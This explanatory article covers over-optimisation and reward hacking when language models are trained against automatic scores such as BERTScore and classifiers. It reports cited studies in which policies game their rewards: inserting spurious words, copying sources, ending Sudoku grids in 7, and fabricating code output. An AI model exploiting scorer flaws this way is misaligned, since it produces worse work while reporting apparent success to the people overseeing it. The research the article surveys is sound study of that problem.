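# Over-optimisation of proxy scores when training models to rewrite text

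## Training a rewriting model with an automatic score

A language model can be trained with an automatic score to rewrite text, whether to make it politer, simpler or shorter, or to translate it. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce rewrites like those that scored highly. The score only approximates what people want from a rewrite, and with enough training it can keep rising while the rewrites get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and usually treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

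In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite hostile posts in online debates, on topics such as abortion, so that other participants could accept them and the argument stayed intact. A discussion platform might offer these rewrites to the people who wrote the posts. In one example, the original is so heated that its reasoning is hard to follow, and its writer shows little interest in anyone else's opinion. The model's version uses calmer language and ends more openly, while keeping the gist.

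A good rewrite of such a post at least keeps the point and changes the tone. A model could keep the point by returning the post unchanged, or be polite by replacing it with a line thanking all participants, but doing both is harder. No formula computes either property. People judge by reading whether the two texts make the same argument and whether a forum would tolerate the rewrite.

These are the *intended properties* of the rewrite. A program can compute only a *proxy score*, an automatic score that stands in for an intended property. Ziegenbein and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their contextual vectors, for meaning and a classifier trained on human labels for tone. Training tries to raise the *reward*, a single number that combines one or more proxy scores.

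### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained a *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any source text. Training starts from a *reference policy*, a fixed model that can already do the task passably after being given a good prompt or brief training on worked examples.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained models to rewrite toxic social media posts. In their procedure, the model generates several different rewrites of each post by random sampling. The reward function scores each rewrite by adding a similarity score to a weighted classifier estimate that the text is non-toxic. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward for that post's rewrites from each rewrite's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of above-average rewrites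 slightly more likely and those of below-average rewrites slightly less likely.

Suppose four rewrites of one post earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the update weights them by roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These weights depend only on the rewards, so if the classifier gave the best-scoring rewrite 0.9 by mistake, the update reinforces that rewrite as strongly as it would a real improvement.

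This method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). REINFORCE, an older algorithm, draws one output per source and makes that output more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with a predicted reward. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) applied REINFORCE to simplifying sentences. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adds a second model that estimates how well a half-written text is likely to score, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. Best-of-n selection samples n rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

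Most of the training set-ups also lower the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The choice among these algorithms matters less here than one might expect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found over-optimisation with both PPO and best-of-n. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, argue that the underlying problem is that bad text can receive high rewards, and that this is separate from the choice of algorithm.

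### Why designers settle for a score

The obvious alternative is to train the model to imitate examples that pair a hostile post with a good human rewrite. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, notes that such pairs are hard to find or create for many styles. One well-known collection has about 11,000 pairs for toxic posts, but Yu and colleagues say such data is prohibitively expensive to build and that even hand-written rewrites often drift from the original stance. They used only a fifth of the collection's training pairs, filtered for similarity of meaning, and relied on the reward for the rest of the training. Ziegenbein and colleagues had no training pairs for inappropriate arguments. Two years later, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, still reported a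 lack of training data with individual edits marked.

People could do the scoring instead. The 2024 argument study had 35,537 inappropriate posts to train on, so with eight rewrites per post, a single pass would need about 284,000 human ratings. Those ratings would soon be out of date, because the policy changes as it learns and starts to produce rewrites that no rater has seen. Pang and colleagues consider repeated rounds of new annotation effective but worry about the cost, particularly where the raters must be professional translators. Gao and colleagues judged human labels too expensive even for a study of over-optimisation, and used a large model in place of the human judge.

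An automatic score gets round both shortages. Pang and colleagues point out that rating a text is often easier than writing a model answer. A few thousand human labels can therefore train a classifier that then rates any number of rewrites. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, adds the historical reason that researchers in translation and summarisation already used metrics, designed as stand-ins for human judgement, to compare finished systems. Training directly on the metric removed a mismatch, since researchers had until then trained models to predict the next word of a human text but evaluated them on something else. Gehrmann also warns that no single objective number can represent the value of a piece of generated language.

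### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes how Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

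As a general claim this is too strong. Whether the law holds in a given case depends, among other things, on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values compared with the goal itself. Gao and colleagues work through a mild case. Let the proxy score be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

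$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, that is half a point. The designers get less than the score promised, but they never lose by pushing further.

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer) as the truth. They used it to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Well-behaved noise in the small models' scores can't produce that fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, offers the explanation that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scoring model's training data,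 where its scores have little to support them.

*Over-optimisation* is the stage after the peak, when the proxy score keeps rising but the intended property gets worse. Two other problems resemble it.

Over-optimisation requires a score that was useful to begin with. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the extreme case of a reward equal to the true reward with its sign flipped. Training on it does terrible damage, but the score was bad from the start. They therefore count a score as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars, so that the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits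 indefinitely. For a rewriting model, an easy check before training is to have people rate a few hundred of the reference policy's outputs and see whether the score agrees with their ratings.

Over-optimisation also differs from an open trade-off between two goals, because in over-optimisation the reward doesn't show the loss. Yu and colleagues compared earlier detoxification systems on the same test posts. DetoxLLM produced non-toxic text 95% of the time with a similarity score of 59, while YOPO managed 82% with a similarity of 89. The human rewrites scored 96% and 77. Each system gave up something, but the scores show what was lost, so a platform can choose between them. Whether a case counts as over-optimisation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If designers train on non-toxicity alone and the rewrites lose the original meaning, the score may still be an excellent measure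 of non-toxicity, but it has failed as a measure of a good rewrite.

### Strict and loose definitions of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means producing outputs that score well through a flaw in the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards form a *hackable* pair, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

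$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In a hypothetical example, policy A makes careful small edits to the hostile posts and averages 0.70 on the proxy score and 3.8 out of 5 from human readers. Policy B adds the same humble disclaimer to every post and averages 0.85 on the proxy score and 2.9 from readers. The proxy score and the reader ratings rank the two policies in opposite orders. One such reversal is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, whether or not training would ever lead from A to B.

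This standard is extremely demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose with some randomness, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose both rewards are scaled so that the best policy gets 1 on each and the worst gets 0, and policy C gets 0.60 on the proxy and 0.50 on the true reward. A mixture that acts as the best policy 55% of the time and as the worst otherwise gets 0.55 on both. C beats this mixture on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The same construction works for any disagreement between the two rewards, however slight. For a finite list of policies, such as a dozen saved checkpoints, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one the designers have.

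Nearly every realistic proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so the label can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that hardly matter in practice, such as an elaborate behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find.

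Pang and colleagues use a looser definition for text generation. They call it *reward gaming* when, as training goes on, a model produces low-quality text with undesirable patterns while its reward settles at a high level. They avoid the word "hacking" because it also covers tampering with the mechanism that issues the reward. Their definition is usable because it describes a training run rather than a pair of functions, but it doesn't specify how poor the text must be. Laidlaw and colleagues do set a threshold, requiring the optimised policy to have less true reward than the base policy.

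These choices can change how a single run is classified. Suppose training starts from a model that readers rate at 2.5, passes through A, rated 3.8, and ends at B, rated 2.9. This is over-optimisation, because quality fell by 0.9 from A to B while the proxy score rose. The disclaimer on every post also looks like reward gaming. By the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues, the run isn't reward hacking, because B is still better than the starting model. It would count as reward hacking if training had started from A.

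### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

Much of the controlled evidence comes from translation, summarisation and simplification. Like rewriting a hostile post, these tasks involve a source text, an output that must preserve its meaning, an automatic score and the training algorithms described above. Zhang and Lapata's reward for simplification was a weighted sum of scores for simplicity, relevance to the source and fluency, and later studies used similar weighted sums for hostile and toxic posts.

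The analogy with translation is weakest when a model copies its input. If a model returns a German sentence unchanged instead of translating it into English, comparing the output with almost any English reference text (a human-written version) will reveal the failure. A paraphrase is in the same language as its source, so the same comparison may miss a copy. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) points out that a paraphrase must keep the meaning *and* differ in wording or syntax, so metrics borrowed from translation may not suit it.

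*Polly Want a Cracker* (Mao and Lee, 2019) tested how well a program could score on paraphrasing by returning its input unchanged. On a set of paired tweets, the program scored 65.26 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with reference texts, while the best published model scored 45.74. On image captions, where the references differ much more from the input, the program scored only 19.0, against 44.0 for the best published model. The tweet result shows that BLEU was a poor measure of paraphrasing on that dataset before any model was trained to maximise it, and training on it would reward a model for copying its input.

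A good simplification keeps most of its source. Zhang and Lapata found that 73% of the words in one set of human simplifications were copied from the original, and 83% in sets built from Wikipedia. They also found that ordinary models learned to copy the source or make only trivial changes. Sometimes a sentence should be left unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) allows for this with a reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that loses 0.5 when the output repeats the source, unless the human reference repeats it too.

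Rewriting a hostile post is closer to translation in this one respect, because the tone score penalises an unchanged copy. In the evaluation by Ziegenbein and colleagues, an exact copy got 1.000 for similarity and 0.000 for appropriateness. Plain paraphrasing has no such second score unless the designers add one, so results from translation may well understate how easily a paraphrasing model can score highly without producing a useful paraphrase.

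## How BERTScore, classifiers and learned metrics score a rewrite

BLEU credits only exact matches with a reference text, so it penalises good synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *BERTScore* with the reference text "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the words "people like" match exactly. BERTScore instead measures how similar the words are to those in the reference.

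### The BERTScore calculation

BERT is a language model trained to predict missing words from the words around them. For each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), it produces a vector, usually of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on context, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the tokens are, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

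Suppose the reference text is "taxes hurt workers" and the model writes "taxes harm taxpayers". The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Reference text | taxes | harm | taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxes | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| hurt | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| workers | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Recall asks how much of the reference text the output covers. It takes the highest number in each row (0.95, 0.90 and 0.60) and averages them, which gives 0.82. Precision asks how much of the output has support in the reference text. It takes the highest number in each column (0.95, 0.90 and 0.75), and the average is 0.87. F1, the usual final score, combines the two and comes to 0.84. With $x_i$ for the vectors of the reference text and $y_j$ for those of the output, the formulas are

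$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

BERTScore matches greedily, pairing each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a match. Here "taxpayers" pairs with "taxes", which is already matched, so precision barely falls even though the rewrite has changed who gets hurt. The formula has no term for who does what to whom, and word order affects the score only through its effect on the vectors.

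Zhang and colleagues also offer two optional adjustments. One gives more weight to tokens that are rare in the reference texts. If "workers" counted three times as much as the other words, recall would drop from 0.82 to 0.73. The weighting helped on image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

The other adjustment, rescaling, corrects for the fairly high raw scores that even unrelated sentences tend to get. *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, a 2026 study of reading language from brain recordings, reports that fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still earned non-trivial BERTScores. To rescale, Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline $b$, then replaced each score $F$ with $(F-b)/(1-b)$. With a baseline of 0.70, the 0.84 above becomes 0.47.

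Rescaling BERTScore never changes which of two outputs scores higher. If BERTScore is the only reward, rescaling also has no effect on GRPO, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. But if BERTScore is added to a classifier's score, rescaling with a baseline of 0.70 makes every difference in similarity more than three times as large, which gives similarity more weight in the combined reward.

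### Scoring against a reference text or against the source

The formula works on any two texts. Someone training a model to rewrite hostile posts usually has no reference texts, so the natural choice is to compare the rewrite with its source. An exact copy of the source then gets the highest possible score, because every token matches itself with a cosine of 1, which makes precision, recall and F1 all equal 1.0. Practically every real edit lowers the score. When the comparison is with a reference text, an exact copy of the reference also scores highest, but the policy doesn't have the reference when it writes, whereas it always has the source as part of its input.

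Changing one word can greatly lower a rewrite's similarity score. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) trained models to turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. Changing "first" to "best" in the source sentence "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress" lowers its BLEU score against the source from 100 to 64.8, and its score on an embedding-based similarity model from 100 to 81.9. Across their restaurant and business reviews, human rewrites averaged only 22.5 on BLEU against the source. If that score were the only reward, human rewrites would rank far below unchanged copies of the source, which score 100.

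*On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* reports that BERTScore agrees better with human ratings when it compares a paraphrase with the source than with a human-written reference. On English tweets, its correlation with human ratings was 0.49 using the source and 0.47 using the reference. On a Chinese dataset, the figures were 0.40 and 0.33. BLEU's correlation on the tweets was slightly negative either way. The paper attributes this to metrics becoming less reliable as the two texts share fewer words, and 84% of the Chinese candidates were closer in wording to the source than to the reference.

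These correlations mix two things that people want from a paraphrase, the same meaning and different words. To separate them, the study selected pairs of candidates for the same source. In pairs that had changed the wording about equally but differed in how well they kept the meaning, differences in BERTScore correlated well with differences in human ratings (0.79 on the tweets). In other pairs, both candidates kept the meaning equally well, but one had changed more words. When at least one of them was still very close to the source, the correlation was −0.42, so the candidate that people rated lower tended to get the higher BERTScore. That figure comes from only 192 pairs, though the Chinese data gave a similar one (−0.35).

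People didn't want ever more rewording, however. The study measured changed wording by edit distance, on a scale from 0 for an exact copy to 1. Above about 0.35, further changes made almost no difference to the ratings. ParaScore, the metric that the study proposes, builds in this threshold. For a source $X$, a reference text $R$ and a candidate $C$ at distance $d$ from the source,

$$\text{ParaScore}=\max\big(\text{Sim}(X,C),\,\text{Sim}(R,C)\big)+\omega\,D(d),$$

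where Sim is BERTScore, $\omega$ is a weight, and

$$D(d)=\begin{cases}0.35 & \text{if } d>0.35\\[2pt] \dfrac{1.35}{0.35}\,d-1 & \text{if } d\le 0.35.\end{cases}$$

In the study's example, the source is "NLP is a potential research field". A rewrite that replaces "potential" with "promising" has a distance of 0.21 from the source, a human rating of 0.4 out of 1, and a wording term of −0.19. The rewrites "NLP is a promising study area" and "The NLP field has high potential" have distances of 0.53 and 0.79. Both have a human rating of 1.0 and get the full 0.35 for wording.

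The wording term removes the incentive to copy only if its weight, $\omega$, is large enough. An exact copy gets −1 for wording, so its total is $1-\omega$. A thorough paraphrase with similarity $S$ totals $S+0.35\,\omega$, which is higher than the copy's total only if $S>1-1.35\,\omega$. If $\omega$ is 0.1, the paraphrase needs a similarity above 0.865. If $\omega$ is 0.02, it needs a similarity above 0.973, so the copy will often score higher.

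On the original tweets, ParaScore without a reference text correlated with human ratings at 0.492, almost the same as plain BERTScore against the source (0.491). The study then added unchanged source sentences as candidates, equal in number to 20% of the inputs, and rated them zero. BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.316, while ParaScore's rose slightly to 0.496. The original data had too few near-copies to show that BERTScore rewards copying. The study describes adding copies as a rather artificial way to test for this.

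### Negations, numbers and names

A rewrite can stay close to its source's wording and still reverse its meaning. BERTScore is particularly poor at detecting changed numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%. In another example, "Revenue increased by 4%" scores 0.964 against the same sentence with 3.56% and 0.976 against the version with 40%, so BERTScore rates the tenfold error as the closer match. This is partly because the tokeniser splits "3.56" into three tokens but keeps "4" and "40" as one token each, and greedy matching then pairs "4" with "40".

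Huang and colleagues tested this at scale by altering numbers in financial texts. When they compared the altered values nearest to and farthest from the original number in the same sentence, BERTScore ranked them correctly 92% of the time for random changes and 83% for rule-based changes such as a shifted decimal. When they compared pairs from different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes fell to 48%, no better than guessing. They stress the 48% figure, but the same-sentence test is closer to GRPO, which only compares rewrites of one source. Error rates of 8% and 17% are still high for a test that compares the smallest available change with the largest.

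Swapped names cause similar trouble, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on question pairs made by such swaps. It scored a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 76% on ordinary question pairs. BLEU fell from 71% on ordinary pairs to 53% on swapped ones. They present this as a sign of BERTScore's robustness, which is fair relative to BLEU, but BERTScore still got nearly a third of the comparisons wrong.

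Two larger tests of such errors seem to contradict each other. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) introduced one error at a time into machine translations and checked whether each metric scored the damaged version below the undamaged one. The 35 kinds of error included negations, wrong numbers and replaced names. BERTScore and other recent metrics mostly passed, with accuracies above 95%. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tested whether each metric scored a correct paraphrase in different words above a near-copy of the reference text with one serious error. For the reference text "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase was "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the near-copy was "Emerging economies won't remain weak". BERTScore gave the correct paraphrase the higher score only 65% of the time, and 61% when *MENLI* counted only errors of meaning. Most of the standard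 metrics did worst on names, numbers and pronouns.

Both results can be right, because BERTScore penalises an inserted "not", but often less than it penalises faithful rewording. Which test matters more for training depends on what the policy produces. A group of sampled rewrites will usually include some that change little and some that reword heavily. If one that changes little has dropped a "not", this is the situation Chen and Eger tested.

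Hanna and Bojar (2021) found in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* that BERTScore misses small errors mainly when the flawed translation's wording is close to the reference text. It scored a second correct translation above a flawed one in 75.5% of their cases overall, but in only 43% of cases involving function words such as prepositions. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) found that, on translated news, BERT-based metrics gave clearly higher scores to non-paraphrases with many shared words than to true paraphrases with few. On sentence pairs made by swapping words, the metrics tended to score the true paraphrase higher.

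### Classifiers as rewards

Similarity scores can't distinguish a polite rewrite from a rude one, so designers add a classifier that returns the probability that the output has the desired property, for example 0.93 that the text is appropriate. Some rewards use this probability directly, but Liu and colleagues used its logarithm, which penalises low values much more. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.50 adds 0.49 to a plain reward and 3.9 to a logarithmic one. When the probability is close to 1, a given increase adds almost the same amount to both.

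This probability is the classifier's confidence in a label, not a measure of how polite the text is. A rewrite that scores 0.99 may be no politer than one that scores 0.95, and may just contain more of the features that went with the label "appropriate" in the training data. If the reward includes the probability, training will still push the policy's rewrites from 0.95 towards 0.99.

The classifier is trained on texts that people wrote, some acceptable and some not. These rarely include texts that are polite but empty, or that repeat a courteous phrase in every sentence, because few people write like that. The classifier therefore has few or no examples to teach it that such texts are bad. It may also have learned to predict the label from an incidental feature of the texts.

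Liu and colleagues found that in a set of Amazon reviews, the word "game" appeared 58 times in the positive training reviews and 7,548 times in the negative ones, while "phone" appeared mostly in positive reviews. A sentiment classifier trained on this data can do well by using product words as signs of sentiment. When people rewrote reviews to reverse the sentiment, the classifier assigned the intended label to only 43% of their rewrites, compared with 83% of the outputs of a policy that had learned to insert "game" and "phone". A larger classifier based on BERT did little better, with 51% for the human rewrites and 70% for the policy's.

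Length can be a similar cue. If the rude posts in the training data happen to be short, a classifier may rate a longer text as more appropriate whatever it contains. Gehrmann cites research in which scoring models gave higher scores to longer answers, and other studies in which they gave higher scores to confident answers or more weight to style than to content.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

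BERTScore uses BERT as it is, while learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are also trained on texts that people have rated. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes how this works for BLEURT. A BERT model reads the reference text and the output, and an extra layer turns its vectors into a single number. The model is first trained on Wikipedia sentences altered by a program, then on human-rated translations from WMT, a yearly translation competition. This last stage reduces the squared difference between the model's number and the human rating.

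COMET works in a similar way but also takes the source text as input. Quality estimation models don't need a reference translation, so they can score any translation whose source is available. This makes them convenient as rewards, because training can use source texts that nobody has translated.

Squared error is averaged over the rated examples, so if almost no translation in the data drops a "not", the model can score dropped negations very inaccurately with little effect on its average error. Anschütz and colleagues give an example of a sentence that both paraphrases and negates its reference text. A recent version of BLEURT scores it 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. By their measure, that version is about as sensitive to a misspelled word (0.06) as to a wrong number (0.05).

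They also trained a small BLEURT model on tens of thousands of negated sentences, labelled 0, and an equal number of paraphrases, labelled 1. Its sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard version. But its sensitivity to wrong numbers was still only 0.09, and its sensitivity to wrong gender pronouns was 0.02, lower than the standard version's 0.10.

Metrics that work without a reference text can make stranger errors. Karpinska and colleagues found that scores from COMET-QE, a quality estimation version of COMET, shifted more when words were repeated or misspelled than when a name was changed, or even when the translation was replaced with one of a different sentence. They tested only translations into English, so results for other languages may differ. It is also unclear whether a metric trained on ratings of translations would work on rewritten forum posts. Zhang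 and colleagues warned in 2019 that metrics trained on ratings may generalise poorly to new domains, even within one language and task.

### Agreement with people and safety as a reward

Researchers usually justify a metric by its correlation with human ratings, and learned metrics correlate best. In Chen and Eger's comparison on individual translations, BLEURT reached 0.71, COMET 0.68 and BERTScore 0.62. But for several reasons, BLEURT may not make the best reward of the three.

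A metric's high correlation with human ratings may come from averaging. For German-to-English translation, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between the average BERTScores and average human ratings of 16 systems, but a rank correlation of 0.55 for individual sentences. Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of 0.55 means that BERTScore and the raters put about 78% of pairs of translations in the same order. Some of the disagreement on the rest is surely noise in the human ratings. But the sentence-level correlation is the one that matters for training, because training uses the score of each individual rewrite.

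The texts behind the correlation also come from systems that nobody had trained to maximise the metric. Near-copies were rare in the paraphrase ratings, which is why BERTScore looked as good as ParaScore until the study added some. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for changes that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore much. It found swapped pronouns, changed dates and numbers, and "a" in place of "an", and in some examples the score rose slightly. When the researchers turned these changes into general rules and applied them to a whole dataset, only some of the texts avoided a large drop in BERTScore, so an average over the dataset would have understated the problem. Training also searches for texts with high scores, and it can settle on exactly the cases where the damage barely lowers the score.

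A metric that correlates less with human ratings can still be safer in some respects. Chen and Eger built metrics from natural language inference models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. These metrics reached a correlation of only about 0.45 with ratings of individual translations, well below BERTScore. But they scored the correct paraphrase above a near-copy containing an error in more than 85% of cases, and in 92% when the error was one of meaning. Anyone choosing a reward by correlation alone would have rejected them. However, they did little better than chance when the errors were misspellings or jumbled word order.

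Gehrmann argues that reward models have the same problems as evaluation metrics. Both take in a text and output a number meant to match human judgement, and both pick up spurious cues in the same way. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. By Gehrmann's count, less than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field.

To show the drawback of this, Gehrmann used a test on which others had compared reward models. The task is to pick the translation people rated higher from a pair with close ratings. Nobody had tried a translation metric on it, so Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 quality estimation model with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two best general models from the earlier comparison, both released in 2024. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

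| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

CometKiwi was clearly the best on translations into Chinese and came within a point of the best on translations into German. It fell far behind on translations into English, where its 59% was not far above guessing. The result supports only the modest claim that a small specialised metric can match much larger models on some of their own tests.

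In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked large models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. The best correlation with human judgements was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained specifically for the task. Two of the large models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 89% of the summaries, although human raters had agreed with one another on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models respond to similar features of the text. If so, a policy that gets undeserved high scores from one may well get them from the other.

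Despite these similarities, Gehrmann advises against merging the two kinds of model. Because scores are least reliable on rare kinds of text, a metric used as the reward can't also replace the evaluation.

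## How training spreads a rare scoring error

Suppose that 1% of a policy's rewrites contain a flaw that the scorer wrongly rewards, so that a flawed rewrite always outscores a good one. The policy writes eight rewrites of each source text, the scorer selects the one with the highest score, and a new policy learns to imitate the selected rewrites. A flawed rewrite is selected whenever the eight include at least one, which happens for $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%, of the sources. The new policy therefore produces the flaw about 8% of the time. A second round raises the share to 47%, and a third raises it to 99%.

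If $p_t$ is the flawed share after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1}=1-(1-p_t)^8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t=1-(1-p_0)^{8^t}.$$

Three rounds have the same effect as picking the best of 512 rewrites by the original policy. Someone who read 100 of that policy's rewrites before training would have had a 37% chance of seeing no flawed ones.

GRPO pushes the model towards the winners, though it doesn't copy them outright. If a group has one flawed rewrite and seven good ones that all get the same, slightly lower reward, the flawed rewrite gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A gap of 0.5 in reward gives practically the same weights as a gap of 0.05, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

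### What slows the spread

The calculation assumes that the new policy imitates the winners exactly, that a rewrite with the flaw always wins, and that the flaw is equally likely to appear for every source text. None of these assumptions holds fully in real training.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer version of the same loop, with image generators in mind. Users pick one of $K$ images, and the chance of picking an image is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so a flawed output can lose. If a flawed output is three times as likely to win as any one of its rivals, best-of-8 raises its share from 1% to only 2.4% in the first round. Ferbach and colleagues show that no round can multiply an output's share by more than $K$. They also prove that if each new model learns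 only from the picked outputs, and can imitate them perfectly, the process still converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce. Under those conditions, a weaker advantage slows the process but does not change where it ends.

Mixing in original data changes the level at which the flawed share settles. If half of each round's training examples come from the original policy and half from the winners, the flawed share in the first example rises from 1% to about 4%, 16% and 38% over the first three rounds, then settles at about 50%, still fifty times the starting share.

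The flaw may also be concentrated in a few sources. If the policy always produces it for 1% of the sources and never for the rest, the eight candidates for each source are either all flawed or all sound, so selection cannot favour flawed candidates over sound ones. The share of flawed rewrites then stays at 1% unless the flaw spreads from one kind of source to another.

It also matters whether outputs that exploit the error score higher than good ones or only the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker to which they had added faults. One fault gave any answer containing a certain word a score of 1, the same as a correct answer. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. When it was "Certainly",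 they mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a correct checker.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. The less common phrases usually faded during training if they tended to appear in worse answers, and spread if they tended to appear in better ones. So a rare error doesn't always spread. But these phrases were all fairly common to begin with, and a continuous score like BERTScore can rate a flawed rewrite higher than a good one.

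Random scoring errors do much less damage, because the policy can't learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions in a maths training run. The model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% with correct rewards, though another model collapsed at an error rate of 30%. Pang and colleagues showed that a far smaller error can be much worse if it follows a pattern. Their experiments covered three ways a scorer can come to reward bad text.

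### Mislabelled training data

People who label examples sometimes repeat the same mistake. Pang and colleagues imagine annotators who carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. They studied this kind of error with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid obeys the rules. The policy reads the first 36 to 80 digits of a completed 81-digit grid and writes the rest. Like a rewrite, the output has to fit a given source, but its correctness is a matter of fact.

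In one experiment, a classifier learned to estimate the probability that a grid is valid from a million labelled examples, half of them labelled valid. The examples labelled valid included 500 planted invalid grids, or 0.05% of all the data. These were the only examples that ended in the digit 7.

The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tested. When they used the classifier as the reward, about 85% of the policy's outputs soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true figure never reached 15%.

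As a comparison, they trained another policy only to imitate the 500,000 examples labelled valid, including the planted ones. It produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Only 0.1% of its examples ended in 7, so imitation did little to encourage that ending, whereas reward training strongly encouraged it because the ending earned a high reward whatever came before it.

### Accidental correlations

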